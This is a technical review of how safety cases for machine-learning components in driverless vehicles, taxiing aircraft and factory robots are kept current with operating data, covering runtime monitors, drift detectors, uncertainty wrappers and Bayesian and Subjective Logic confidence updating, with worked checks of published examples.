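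The choice of denominator can mislead as well. Misses per 1,000 miles depend on both how many pedestrians a car meets and how reliably it detects them. If a company moved half its cars from city streets to motorways, its miss rate per mile could improve even if the detector had become worse. Measuring misses per pedestrian encountered avoids this problem, but the company then has to count the pedestrians.

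A metric may also measure something different from the claim. Herd and Heinemann monitor a neural network that detects traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%, which supports the claim about its performance. Their safety performance indicator (SPI) records a violation if the share of nearby cones that the network misses in a single frame exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 5%, one missed cone would breach it in any frame with fewer than 20 nearby cones, even if the network was performing as it did in the tests. Engineers would need to set the threshold for single frames separately or add up the misses over many frames.

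### Getting the measurements

Herd and Heinemann can count missed cones because their simulator stores the position of every cone, but a car on a real road has no such record. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for a driverless vehicle at a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers may want to monitor the probability that the vehicle misses a pedestrian, but they cannot measure it directly. The specialists who built the detector may offer substitutes, such as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, or the time of day, weather and vehicle speed, which all affect how well it detects pedestrians. Each substitute adds to the safety case the assumption that it correlates with the real miss rate.

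The choice of indicator also affects the vehicle's design, because the vehicle needs sensors, computing power and an interface for passing the figure from one piece of software to another. Schubert and colleagues worked on a German research project with four prototype vehicles, where it was often unclear what information the teams needed from one another. They addressed this with a process that assigns roles. Safety engineers work down from the hazards to the figures they need, while the specialists for each function work up from the ways it can fail. System engineers know how the parts connect, and a coordinator documents the decisions so that others can trace the reason for each one. The team assumes that companies have similar internal processes but knows of none that is public.

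Collaborative robots, which work next to people in factories, may be an easier case. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) looked for indicators that engineers can extract from the safety case and use while the robot is running. They draw on the standards for these robots and on features such as limits on force and speed. A force limit already has a measurable quantity and a threshold, so engineers mainly have to link it to a claim. For each feature, they examine how well engineers can monitor, assess and update the safety case. They also propose using a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the real robot, to reduce the remaining uncertainty. They note that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

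### Indicators about the indicators

A company that relies on SPIs is making a further claim, that its indicators will reveal when the safety case has become invalid. Ratiu and colleagues set out the argument for this claim in GSN. At the top is the goal that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three goals support it:

- The company has defined enough suitable SPIs, including leading ones that give it time to react.
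- It reliably collects violations and analyses them in time.
- It responds adequately by updating the safety case, restricting operation or changing the system.

They then apply Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method to their own argument and find 11 challenges to it. One is that there may be no good enough set of SPIs for a complex and changing environment. Another is that a company may identify the cause of a violation too late. To detect such failures, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the ordinary SPIs are working.

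The most important meta-SPI records any loss, such as a crash, that happened without a breach of any SPI lower in the argument. Such a loss means that the early warnings failed and engineers need to add or change indicators. A related meta-SPI compares the levels of the argument. If the shuttle's near misses exceeded their threshold while every indicator for the detector and brakes stayed within its limits, the argument would be missing something between the two levels.

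Other meta-SPIs cover how the organisation handles SPI violations. One detects when new violations of an SPI arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones, which means that the company is falling behind and should take immediate precautions. Another tracks violations with no known cause. A third detects when violations of the same SPI continue after the company has responded, which means that the response was ineffective.

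These checks require little new data because they mostly compare records the company already keeps. For the same reason, they can't detect an event that nobody recorded. The check that registers unexpected losses also comes too late to prevent the first one. Ratiu and colleagues describe the set of checks as incomplete and have not yet validated it in practice.

### Claims that no number covers

Some of the most important claims in a safety case have no natural measure. According to Habli, a typical safety argument depends, among other things, on the claims that the list of hazards is sufficient and that the safety measures the company left out were not reasonably practicable. Monitoring can provide a counterexample to the first claim by revealing a hazard missing from the list, but no measurement shows how many others are missing.

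A display of indicators can make a hazard that nobody listed harder to notice. In 2023, Denney and colleagues presented software that colours the goals in a GSN diagram according to incoming data. A goal turns green only if all its sub-goals are green. An unlisted hazard has no goal in the diagram, so every goal can be green while the hazard is present.

*Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Fog's effect on a camera is a known unknown, because engineers know that fog makes the camera less reliable but nobody has yet established by how much. They can monitor visibility in this case. An unknown unknown is a condition that engineers haven't thought of. Nobody can list all of these in advance, so Schleiß and colleagues propose monitors that let a system recognise when it has entered an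 unfamiliar and possibly hazardous condition. The system then takes an immediate safety measure, and engineers begin a redesign. According to Denney and Pai, the monitors can also lead to changes in the assurance case itself. Such a monitor does not need to identify the hazard, but it does need some sign that the situation is unusual. It would probably not have helped with the robotaxis in San Francisco, because a stationary car in a city street looks ordinary.

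A company could also count the incidents that match no entry in its hazard list. A rising count would be a clear warning. A count of zero could mean either that the list is complete or that people have stopped reporting. UL 4600 strongly recommends metrics for a company's safety culture, which might help distinguish these two cases, but such metrics also depend on honest reports.

Habli is more optimistic about surprises, because most theories of safety hold that accidents are rarely unforeseeable. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find, complicated to analyse, or given low priority. If so, a company can learn a good deal about the hazards it has missed by reading incident reports and talking to the people who deal with its vehicles. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore want companies to review all their monitoring criteria regularly, including those that have never reached a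 trigger, and to ask whether they need new ones. In San Francisco, the fire department had the relevant information, most of which would not have appeared in a company's own crash statistics.

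## How can errors be detected when the right answer is unknown?

Engineers cannot directly count the pedestrians that a detector misses on the road, because the car has no record of who was there. If the car had a more reliable way to locate pedestrians, it would use that instead of the detector.

Without a right answer to compare against, engineers look for indirect signs of error using a runtime monitor, software that watches a component or its inputs and reports when an assumption or limit is violated. A monitor can compare live inputs with the training data, estimate how degraded an image is, estimate the probability that each output is wrong, or check for contradictions between sources. A component can still be wrong when all of these signs look normal.

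### Distance from the training data

In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how far live data has moved from the training data. During training, engineers store the distribution of each input feature for each class, such as the brightness of images that show a stop sign. In operation, software collects a batch of new inputs, groups them by the class the model assigned, and compares their distributions with the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system continues. If it is slightly too large, the software collects more data, and if it is far too large, a person or a fallback system takes over.

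One of the distances, named after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*training(*x*) − *F*live(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of inputs with a value of at most *x*. If 20% of the campus shuttle's training images have a brightness of 80 or less, but 55% of this morning's images do, the gap at that point is 0.35, so *D* is at least 0.35.

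The team tested whether this measure of unfamiliarity could also estimate accuracy. On an artificial data set, the estimate was about 93% for four classifiers whose true accuracy was at least 97%. For a linear classifier, which cannot represent the pattern in that data, the estimate was 77%, but true accuracy was 51% in the worst case. The estimate erred on the safe side for the good classifiers but was far too high for the bad one, where a warning mattered most.

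SafeML left open how many inputs to collect and where to set the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) studied both questions in *Keep your Distance*, using a model that classified simulated driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. They calculated that they needed batches of 120 frames, or 4 seconds of driving. The average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083 for inputs that the model misclassified and 0.019 for the others, which supports using this distance to detect errors. But they scored the alarms on an easy task, which was to distinguish batches with 80% of frames correct from batches with every frame wrong. Even so, the balance of true and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving. A detector can also miss a pedestrian in far less than 4 seconds, so the method suits gradual changes better than single errors. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes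 setting the threshold as a challenge.

False alarms add up when software repeats the comparison every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors of distribution shift on a table of personal data for 30 simulated days on which nothing changed. The Population Stability Index, which compares histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on none with 300 or more. With 50 records in ten bins, each bin holds five on average, and chance alone typically changes that count by about two. Maximum mean discrepancy raised almost no false alarms but also missed almost every real shift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did best, raising few false alarms and detecting a shift on up to 90% of the days that had one. Singh also concludes that a stricter significance level greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's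 detailed counts are the same with and without it.

### Monitors trained on degraded data

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, so Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a second model to recognise conditions in which the first performs badly (*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*). Engineers can create such conditions from labelled images, so they know the right answers.

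The team took 4,110 photographs of German speed-limit signs, on which a sign classifier was 98% accurate. They applied five levels of haze and five levels of blur in every combination, which gave 25 data sets and 102,750 images. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each data set and labelled all its images accordingly:

| Classifier's accuracy | Data sets | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Normal operation |
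| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limited speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over control |

Finally, they trained a neural network to predict the label from the image alone. On the road, it would receive the same images as the classifier and would not need to know the right answers. It predicted the correct label for 92% of the test images, whereas always answering "normal operation" would have been correct for 60%.

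The test probably overstates the monitor's accuracy. The team shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly every test image had other versions of the same photograph in the training set. The monitor's label also describes a condition, not whether a particular output is correct. In a data set that only just qualifies as normal, the classifier misreads 3 signs in 10, and the monitor cannot identify which. Training on haze and blur also would not prepare it for a sign with a new design. Vardal and colleagues add that the choice of thresholds affects how many risks the monitor misses and how many false warnings it gives, and that people may switch off a monitor that warns too often.

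### An error estimate for each output

Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed the uncertainty wrapper, which attaches a probability of error to every output of a model without examining the model's internal workings. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its two parts. A quality-impact model estimates the effect of input conditions such as rain or darkness, and a scope-compliance model estimates whether the system is being used where its developers intended.

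The quality-impact model is a decision tree that sorts inputs into groups with similar conditions. Engineers count the model's errors in each group on labelled data and calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. For example, 2 errors in 200 dusk images and 10 errors in 1,000 daylight images are both error rates of 1%, but at 99% confidence the wrapper would report about 4% for dusk and 2% for daylight because there are fewer dusk images.

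This caution is an advantage over the confidence scores many networks produce, which can be high even when the output is wrong. But the estimate is an average for a group. If the detector misses people in hooded suits and the tree has no branch for clothing, the wrapper's uncertainty estimate will be as low for them as for everyone else. The tree also creates hard boundaries, so a tiny change in brightness can move an image into another group and make the estimate jump.

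Engineers can compare the estimated error rates with those observed on labelled data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence, where the estimate is below the observed rate, from underconfidence. Overconfidence is more serious for safety. The comparison does not cover conditions missing from the labelled data.

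### Contradictions between sources

If the campus shuttle's laser scanner registers a person-sized object in the shuttle's path and the detector reports nobody, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. If both miss a person, the comparison doesn't reveal the error. If the scanner misses half of the people the detector misses, perhaps because snow affects both, comparing the two would reveal only half of the detector's misses, however rarely the scanner fails overall.

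Software can also find errors by comparing the detector's outputs over time. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, in the middle of an open road, that person must already have been there when the shuttle was 30 metres away, so the detector missed them earlier. It can also flag objects that flicker, vanish or change class from one frame to the next. These checks miss anyone the detector never finds, because that person produces no inconsistency.

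In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used later observations to train a monitor. Using recordings of real driving, they checked whether the driving software's planned path would have hit another road user, given where that road user actually went. They then trained the monitor, a small network, to predict these conflicts from the planner's internal data and its forecasts of other road users' movements. When the alarm was set to catch half of the conflicts, 37% to 54% of alarms were false, depending on the planner.

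In simulated emergencies, only 5% of the alarms were false at the same detection rate. However, about half of those samples led to a collision, so even a random alarm would have been right about half the time. Ordinary driving contains few conflicts, so a test full of emergencies makes a monitor look more precise than it would be on the road. Braking in response to the alarms cut the simulated collision rate from 64% to 24%.

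### Three monitors on one runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operational design domain. The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training data. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced for correct detections during training.

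The 2,212 synthetic test images showed 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard that also counts a poorly placed outline as an error. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
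|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors catch about half of the errors, which is why Dario and colleagues stress that they complement one another. An image picked at random had a 20% chance of containing an error, so the monitors for operating conditions and image properties did little better than rejecting images at random. Only the monitor for internal values did clearly better. With all three monitors, the system would use 59% of the images, and 18% of those would still contain an error. The team considers the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

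The monitors behaved very differently when the team corrupted the images. With medium noise, the network failed on 60% of the images, and the monitor of image properties caught every failure by rejecting every image. With medium frosted blur, the network failed on 39%, and the same monitor missed about 85% of the failures. A monitor can therefore seem to work very well or very badly depending on which corruption its developers test.

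Some of the rejected or missed errors would not have mattered. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes missed objects that lead to a collision from those that do not, and argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only for the former. This would reduce unnecessary braking, but engineers would need to predict the consequences of an error as well as the error itself.

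### Combining the evidence in one target

A safety case needs to show what a monitor's imperfect detection rate contributes. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, combine it with test results, use outside the intended scope and faults in the test data. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. It may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of encounters. The combined formula is:

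*P* ≤ (*t* + *l*) × (1 − *o* − *d*) + *o* × (1 − *g*)

- *P* is the probability of a miss without a warning.
- *t* is the upper confidence limit on the miss rate in tests.
- *l* is the share of wrong labels in the test data.
- *o* is the probability that an encounter falls outside the intended scope, for example because the car has crossed into France.
- *d* is the share of misses within the scope that a runtime monitor detects.
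- *g* is the share of out-of-scope encounters that the system detects.

The first product covers misses within the intended scope. Kläs and colleagues add *l* because they assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. The second product covers use outside the scope, where they assume the component always fails because nobody can test it representatively there. A strict calculation would use (1 − *o*) × (1 − *d*) in the first product, but in this example the difference is less than one in a million.

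In 100,000 encounters, the target allows 200 misses without a warning. Experts estimate that 50 of the encounters are out of scope. Half of these are abroad, where a GPS check detects 99% of them, so about 25 remain undetected. That leaves 175 permitted misses within the scope. In tests, a monitor detected 85 of 200 misses, and the team uses a cautious lower limit of 30% for its detection rate. The component may therefore miss about 250 signs, because the monitor would catch 75 of them. If 100 labels per 100,000 are wrong, the limit on the miss rate measured in tests falls to 150 per 100,000.

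This limit applies to the upper confidence bound, so the number of observed misses must be lower. At the example's 99.99% confidence, a limit of 150 allows only about 105 observed misses in a test of 100,000 images.

The argument is sensitive to the estimate for out-of-scope use, which usually depends partly on expert judgement. If the experts had estimated 400 encounters instead of 50, about 202 would have gone undetected, which alone would exceed the target whatever the test results.

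To measure *g*, engineers would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and no such sample exists. Kläs and colleagues recommend SafeML and similar detectors as a last line of defence but question whether the argument should give them a number. They do include a number for the GPS check, because engineers can estimate how often it works.

The formula does not include false alarms, so a monitor that rejected every image would have a *d* of 1 and its safety argument would seem excellent. The safety case therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, especially if each one makes a vehicle brake or stop in traffic.

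### The monitor's own safety case

Engineers who rely on a learned monitor because they can't fully trust a learned component need to explain why they trust the monitor. It has its own training data, untested inputs and assumptions, and it may fail on the same inputs as the component. In the runway experiment, heavy noise caused the network to fail on 82% of images, and the monitor of internal values caught failures on only 5%, because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on.

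One approach is to make the monitor simple enough to verify by conventional means. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) proposes surrounding a learned component with low-level monitors that check, for example, the range of its inputs and outputs. A reviewer can read such a rule and test its limits. But a rule for aircraft position gives little evidence of whether the network has found the runway, as the rule's results in the experiment show. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported that safety often depends on monitors without machine learning, but warned against relying on them alone.

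Another approach is to give the monitor its own sensor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, while the monitor, a conventional program, detected obstacles with a laser scanner and could brake. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each drive with the monitor and allowed it to brake in the last 2 seconds before a crash.

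The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network. In normal traffic, however, the share it prevented fell from 76% with the first version to 57% with the last. The better driver avoided many of the hazards that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for it. The result with twice as many vehicles was worse:

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
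|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version drove more safely than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The crash rates are far too high for a real car, and false alarms could not cause accidents in the simulation. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Engineers should therefore measure a monitor's detection rate again whenever the model changes. An independent sensor makes shared failures less likely, but engineers still have to test the monitor and the component together.

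The most direct method is to find the right answers later. Engineers can record images, have people label some of them, and compare the labels with the component's outputs. This is too slow to prevent a collision, but it can show how well both the component and its monitor work. Engineers need a record of individual outputs to do this, because a record of only whether each journey went well gives much less information.

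Engineers should label random samples of both the images that a monitor rejects and those it accepts. Labelling only rejected images saves work, but in the runway experiment it would have missed half of the errors. The monitors in that experiment rejected 41% of images and accepted 59%. The network made errors on 24% of the rejected images and 18% of the accepted ones. Weighting the two error rates by these shares gives 0.41 × 24% + 0.59 × 18%, or about 20%, which is the network's true error rate. The calculation works even if the monitor is poor, provided that both samples are random and the labels are right.

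Labels can be wrong too, especially for images that are also difficult for the component. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong labels from how often people labeling the same image disagree. This method finds careless mistakes but misses errors that everyone makes, such as overlooking a pedestrian in a dark corner.

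## How does operating data change the estimate of risk and confidence?

Engineers begin with an estimate of risk from tests done before approval. Once the system is operating, labelled samples, incident reports and monitor alerts give them counts of successes and failures, and they must decide how much these counts should change the estimate. They may miss a dangerous change if they adjust it too little, or mistake bad luck for a fault if they adjust it too much.

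Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine old and new evidence. Engineers start with a prior, which describes what they believed before seeing the new data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. For counts of successes and failures, the simplest version adds the new counts to the old ones. The campus shuttle's detector missed 8 pedestrians in 20,000 test encounters. Suppose it misses 24 in the first 20,000 after the school opens. Adding the counts gives 32 misses in 40,000, or 0.8 per 1,000, which is below the limit of 1 per 1,000. But the rate since the school opened is 1.2 per 1,000. The old tests lower the combined estimate, even though they reflect a campus with few children.

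Denney and Pai use this kind of inference to recalculate the probability of an accident. Herd and Heinemann depart from it so that a single violation immediately affects confidence in a claim. *CUBICS* keeps the standard inference but applies it separately to each combination of weather and lighting.

### The barriers against a runway overrun

Denney and Pai apply their method to the self-taxiing aircraft on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility. A conventional controller steers along the centreline, using the neural network's estimates of the aircraft's position. The accident to prevent is a lateral overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

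A bow-tie diagram shows how this could happen. Initiating events are on the left, the hazard they can cause is in the middle, and the accident is on the right. Barriers, which are safeguards that can interrupt the sequence, lie along the lines between them. The example contains:

- two initiating events, a controller malfunction and centreline markings that are obscured or not visible;
- a hazard, which is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than the rules allow;
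- four barriers before the hazard: a runtime monitor, a backup controller, redundancy, and a "perception failover" that disengages the neural network when its position estimates go wrong;
- one barrier after the hazard, emergency braking.

Each event has a probability, and each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed. A risk model combines these numbers into the probability of an overrun.

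The safety measurement basis connects the diagram to operational data. It consists of the measures, metrics and indicators, and the links from each to the events, barriers and claims it concerns. For example, the links connect the number of failed disengagements of the neural network to the integrity of the perception failover, and that integrity to the probability of an overrun.

Denney and Pai also want the measurement basis to be consistent with the written safety argument, so they build the argument by working backwards through the diagram. An overrun is sufficiently unlikely if the hazard is sufficiently unlikely, which is true if the barriers work and the initiating events are as rare as the engineers assumed. The argument should use every indicator and contain no number that lacks one.

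### Ten taxi operations

The perception failover worked in 24 of 32 tests before approval. Denney and Pai model its unknown integrity with a beta distribution, Beta(*α*, *β*), where *α* is the number of successes and *β* the number of failures. The mean is *α* / (*α* + *β*), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. The test results give Beta(24, 8), which has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.075.

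From these figures they derive an indicator. They want performance at least one standard deviation better than the mean, which is an integrity of about 0.825, and they translate this into at most 2 failures in 10 operations. (Strictly, 8 successes in 10 is 0.8, slightly below their range.)

Now suppose the airport wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so the operator lets the neural network stay engaged for longer after its position estimate starts to deviate. Small trade-offs like this start practical drift. In the next 10 operations, the barrier fails 4 times. Denney and Pai insist that engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement, even though the operator has changed the barrier. If the operator also loosened the definition of a failure, the data would no longer show the drift.

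Adding the 6 successes and 4 failures to the earlier counts gives Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714. Denney and Pai also reason that the markings must have been obscured on the 4 occasions when the barrier failed, so they raise the probability of that event too. They then suppose that the operator also accepts larger deviations from the centreline and applies emergency braking later.

| Quantity | Before operation | After 10 operations | After braking is loosened too |
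|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Probability of obscured markings | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | About 24 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | About 15 |

The risk ratio is the current probability of an overrun divided by the approved baseline. It is useful because the usual aviation risk categories, which combine five levels of severity with five of probability, are coarse. Both 1.60 and 2.39 per 100,000 fall into the same "low" category. Denney and Pai say that the first modification may be acceptably safe based on the category alone, but the ratio shows that risk has risen by half. They suggest plotting the ratio over time, because a steady rise would be a sign of practical drift.

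Loosening the brakes has a much larger effect because emergency braking is the last barrier on every route to an overrun. Its integrity after the change is about 0.96, and the tenfold rise in risk implies that it was about 0.996 before, so the brakes now fail in about 4% of cases instead of 0.4%. Even with the loosened brakes, an operator would have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations in these conditions without an overrun. The operator can therefore detect the problem much earlier from records of how the barriers perform than from the accident record.

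### Checking the taxiing example

Denney and Pai offer these numbers only as illustrations, but some of them would mislead a safety manager who used the same method on real data.

The four failures breach the indicator, which allows two, but the risk category does not change. Neither result is strong evidence about the barrier. If its integrity were still exactly 0.75, any 10 operations would have a 47% chance of breaching the indicator and a 22% chance of including at least four failures. The estimate fell from 0.75 to 0.714, which is only about half a standard deviation.

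The obscured markings are far more surprising. If they occur in 5% of operations, the chance of meeting them in at least 4 of 10 operations is about 1 in 1,000. The engineers' assumption about the runway is therefore probably wrong, at least for these operations. Yet the estimate rises only to 6.7%, because the prior carries as much weight as 200 earlier operations. An engineer who looked only at the posterior would miss how strongly the data conflict with the assumption.

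Denney and Pai's counts are also inconsistent. They assume the barrier was needed in all 10 operations, but they count the markings as obscured only in the 4 where it failed. If the barrier was needed only 4 times, it failed every time, and its integrity falls to 24/36, or 0.67. If it was needed 10 times, the markings were obscured 10 times, and their estimated probability rises to 9.5%. The risk along this route is roughly proportional to the probability of obscured markings multiplied by the barrier's failure rate, so it rises by a factor of about 1.5 with the published counts, 1.8 if the barrier was needed 4 times, and 2.2 if it was needed 10 times.

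More fundamentally, the 32 tests were of the original barrier and the 10 operations were of the loosened one, so combining them produces an estimate that applies to neither. The loosened barrier worked in 60% of its operations. Ten operations are too few to establish its integrity, and the tests can't make up the shortage because they concern a different rule for disengaging the network.

The approved baseline does not meet the example's target of 1 overrun per million taxi operations, although Denney and Pai assume that it does. The probability of an overrun in these conditions is 16 per million, and 10% of operations take place in them, so they alone would contribute 1.6 overruns per million operations overall. A risk ratio of 1 means only that risk has not changed since approval, not that the approved level was low enough, so engineers need to report the absolute probability beside it.

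The prototype in AdvoCATE, Denney and Pai's safety-case software, uses only the mean of each distribution in the risk model. A barrier with 24 successes in 32 tests therefore affects the result as much as one with 24,000 in 32,000. Denney and Pai plan to carry the full distributions through the calculation. They have not yet explored conservative Bayesian inference, which relies on fewer prior beliefs.

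### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can mean that a component failed in half of 10,000 trials or that nobody has tested it. Subjective Logic separates these cases by splitting an opinion on a claim into belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann calculate them from *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it:

*b* = *r* / *N*

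*d* = *s* / *N*

*u* = *W* / *N*

*N* is the number of observations plus the prior weight *W*, usually 2. With no observations, *u* is 1. The opinion also has a base rate *a*, usually 0.5, which is the probability someone would assign to the claim without any evidence. The expected probability is *b* + *a* × *u*. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, so this part of the method is ordinary Bayesian inference in a different notation.

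The traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

The method uses 0.9558, the estimated share of cones that the network finds, as the degree of belief in a claim about the network's performance. But belief in such a claim should depend on what level of performance it requires. The formulas give the same belief of 0.9558 to a claim that the network finds at least 90% of cones and a claim that it finds at least 97%, although the test results make the first almost certainly true and the second almost certainly false.

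### One violation in ten frames

In operation, Herd and Heinemann divide the camera images into windows of 10 frames. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones, and as a success otherwise. A window with 9 successes and 1 violation gives an opinion on the indicator with *b* = 9/12 = 0.75, *d* = 1/12 = 0.083 and *u* = 2/12 = 0.167. The update rule combines this with the existing opinion on the claim:

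*ω*′claim = ¬*ω*SPI ⊠ (*ω*claim ⊕ *ω*SPI)

Each *ω* is an opinion, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The symbol ⊕ stands for cumulative fusion, which here amounts to adding the counts. The claim now has 2,343 successes and 107 failures, and belief barely moves, from 0.9558 to 0.9555.
2. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief in the indicator. The result is an opinion that a violation has occurred, with a belief of 0.083.
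3. The symbol ⊠ stands for the refuting challenger, an operator from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. It moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the belief in a violation, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the proportion is exactly 0.083, belief falls to 0.876 and disbelief rises to 0.123.

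The third step departs from Bayesian updating. Herd and Heinemann want violations to have a prompt effect because they may require immediate action, whereas a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. Simply adding counts can even raise belief after a violation. Suppose the engineers had raised the uncertainty about the cone test to 0.1, which lowers belief to 0.861. Adding the counts from the window above would raise belief to 0.874, because its nine good frames outweigh the one violation.

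The penalty solves that problem but makes the result depend on how engineers group the data. Suppose that the car records 100 frames, of which 10 are violations, and that the claim starts with a belief of 0.956. The same frames can lead to very different conclusions:

| Treatment of the 100 frames | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| Counts added, no penalty | 0.95 |
| One window of 100 frames | 0.86 |
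| Ten windows with one violation each | 0.41 |
| Ten windows, with all ten violations in the last | 0.16 |

If every later window also contained one violation, belief would keep falling towards zero, even though 90% of frames satisfied the indicator. After a penalty, the number behaves more like an alarm level than an estimate of how often the network finds cones.

The speed of recovery also depends on the engineers' choice of initial uncertainty. With the uncertainty taken directly from the test, belief would need about 440 windows without a violation to recover from the single violation. With an initial uncertainty of 0.1, it would need only two. A safety manager should therefore keep the ordinary estimate beside the penalised one, so that an operator can respond to a violation at once without assuming that the long-run miss rate has changed as much as the penalised estimate.

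Engineers also need to check what counts as a success. The monitor records a frame with no cones as a success because none were missed, so confidence in the detector would grow on an empty road. In a frame with ten cones, the network could miss four without causing a violation, a miss rate of 40% compared with 4% in the tests. In a frame with one cone, a single miss is a violation. If a car passed ten separate cones, one in each frame of a window, there would be a 36% chance of at least one violation even if the network performed as it did in the tests. Fusion then adds these frames to the test results as if one frame and one cone were the same unit of evidence.

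Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a simulator. In one scene, the network missed several cones that were partly hidden behind others, and belief dropped and then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive because it produced little data. The formulas worked as intended in these tests, but the tests don't show whether a fall in belief predicts danger. On a real road, someone would also first have to supply the correct answers against which to check the network's output.

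### From one claim to the whole argument

A fall in belief in one claim should affect the claims above it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns a calculation to each kind of link in a GSN diagram. If a goal needs all its sub-goals, software multiplies their opinions. If any one sub-goal is enough, it combines them with the equivalent of a logical "or". If several independent pieces of evidence concern the same claim, it fuses them.

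Each link also has two opinions, one on the upper claim if the lower one is true and one if it is false. Suppose belief in an item of evidence is 0.9, and the link gives the goal above it a belief of 0.95 if the evidence holds and 0 if it does not. Belief in the goal is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. With the same link values, the single violation that reduced belief in the cone detector's performance from 0.956 to 0.876 would reduce belief in the claim above it from about 0.91 to 0.83.

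The links in a safety argument can matter as much as the evidence. Herd and colleagues analyse an argument with seven goals and three items of evidence, and assign every link a belief of 0.95. With complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal is 0.86. With more realistic evidence, it is 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. More operational data would not raise belief in the top goal above 0.86 unless the engineers also revised their opinions of the links, and those opinions usually come from expert judgement.

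Fusion and multiplication both require independent evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments often violate this requirement, for example when several metrics come from the same data set. If an engineer fused two analyses of the same 2,440 cones, the uncertainty would halve with no new observations. Herd and colleagues also report that few practitioners use quantitative methods, mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance on producing and interpreting the numbers.

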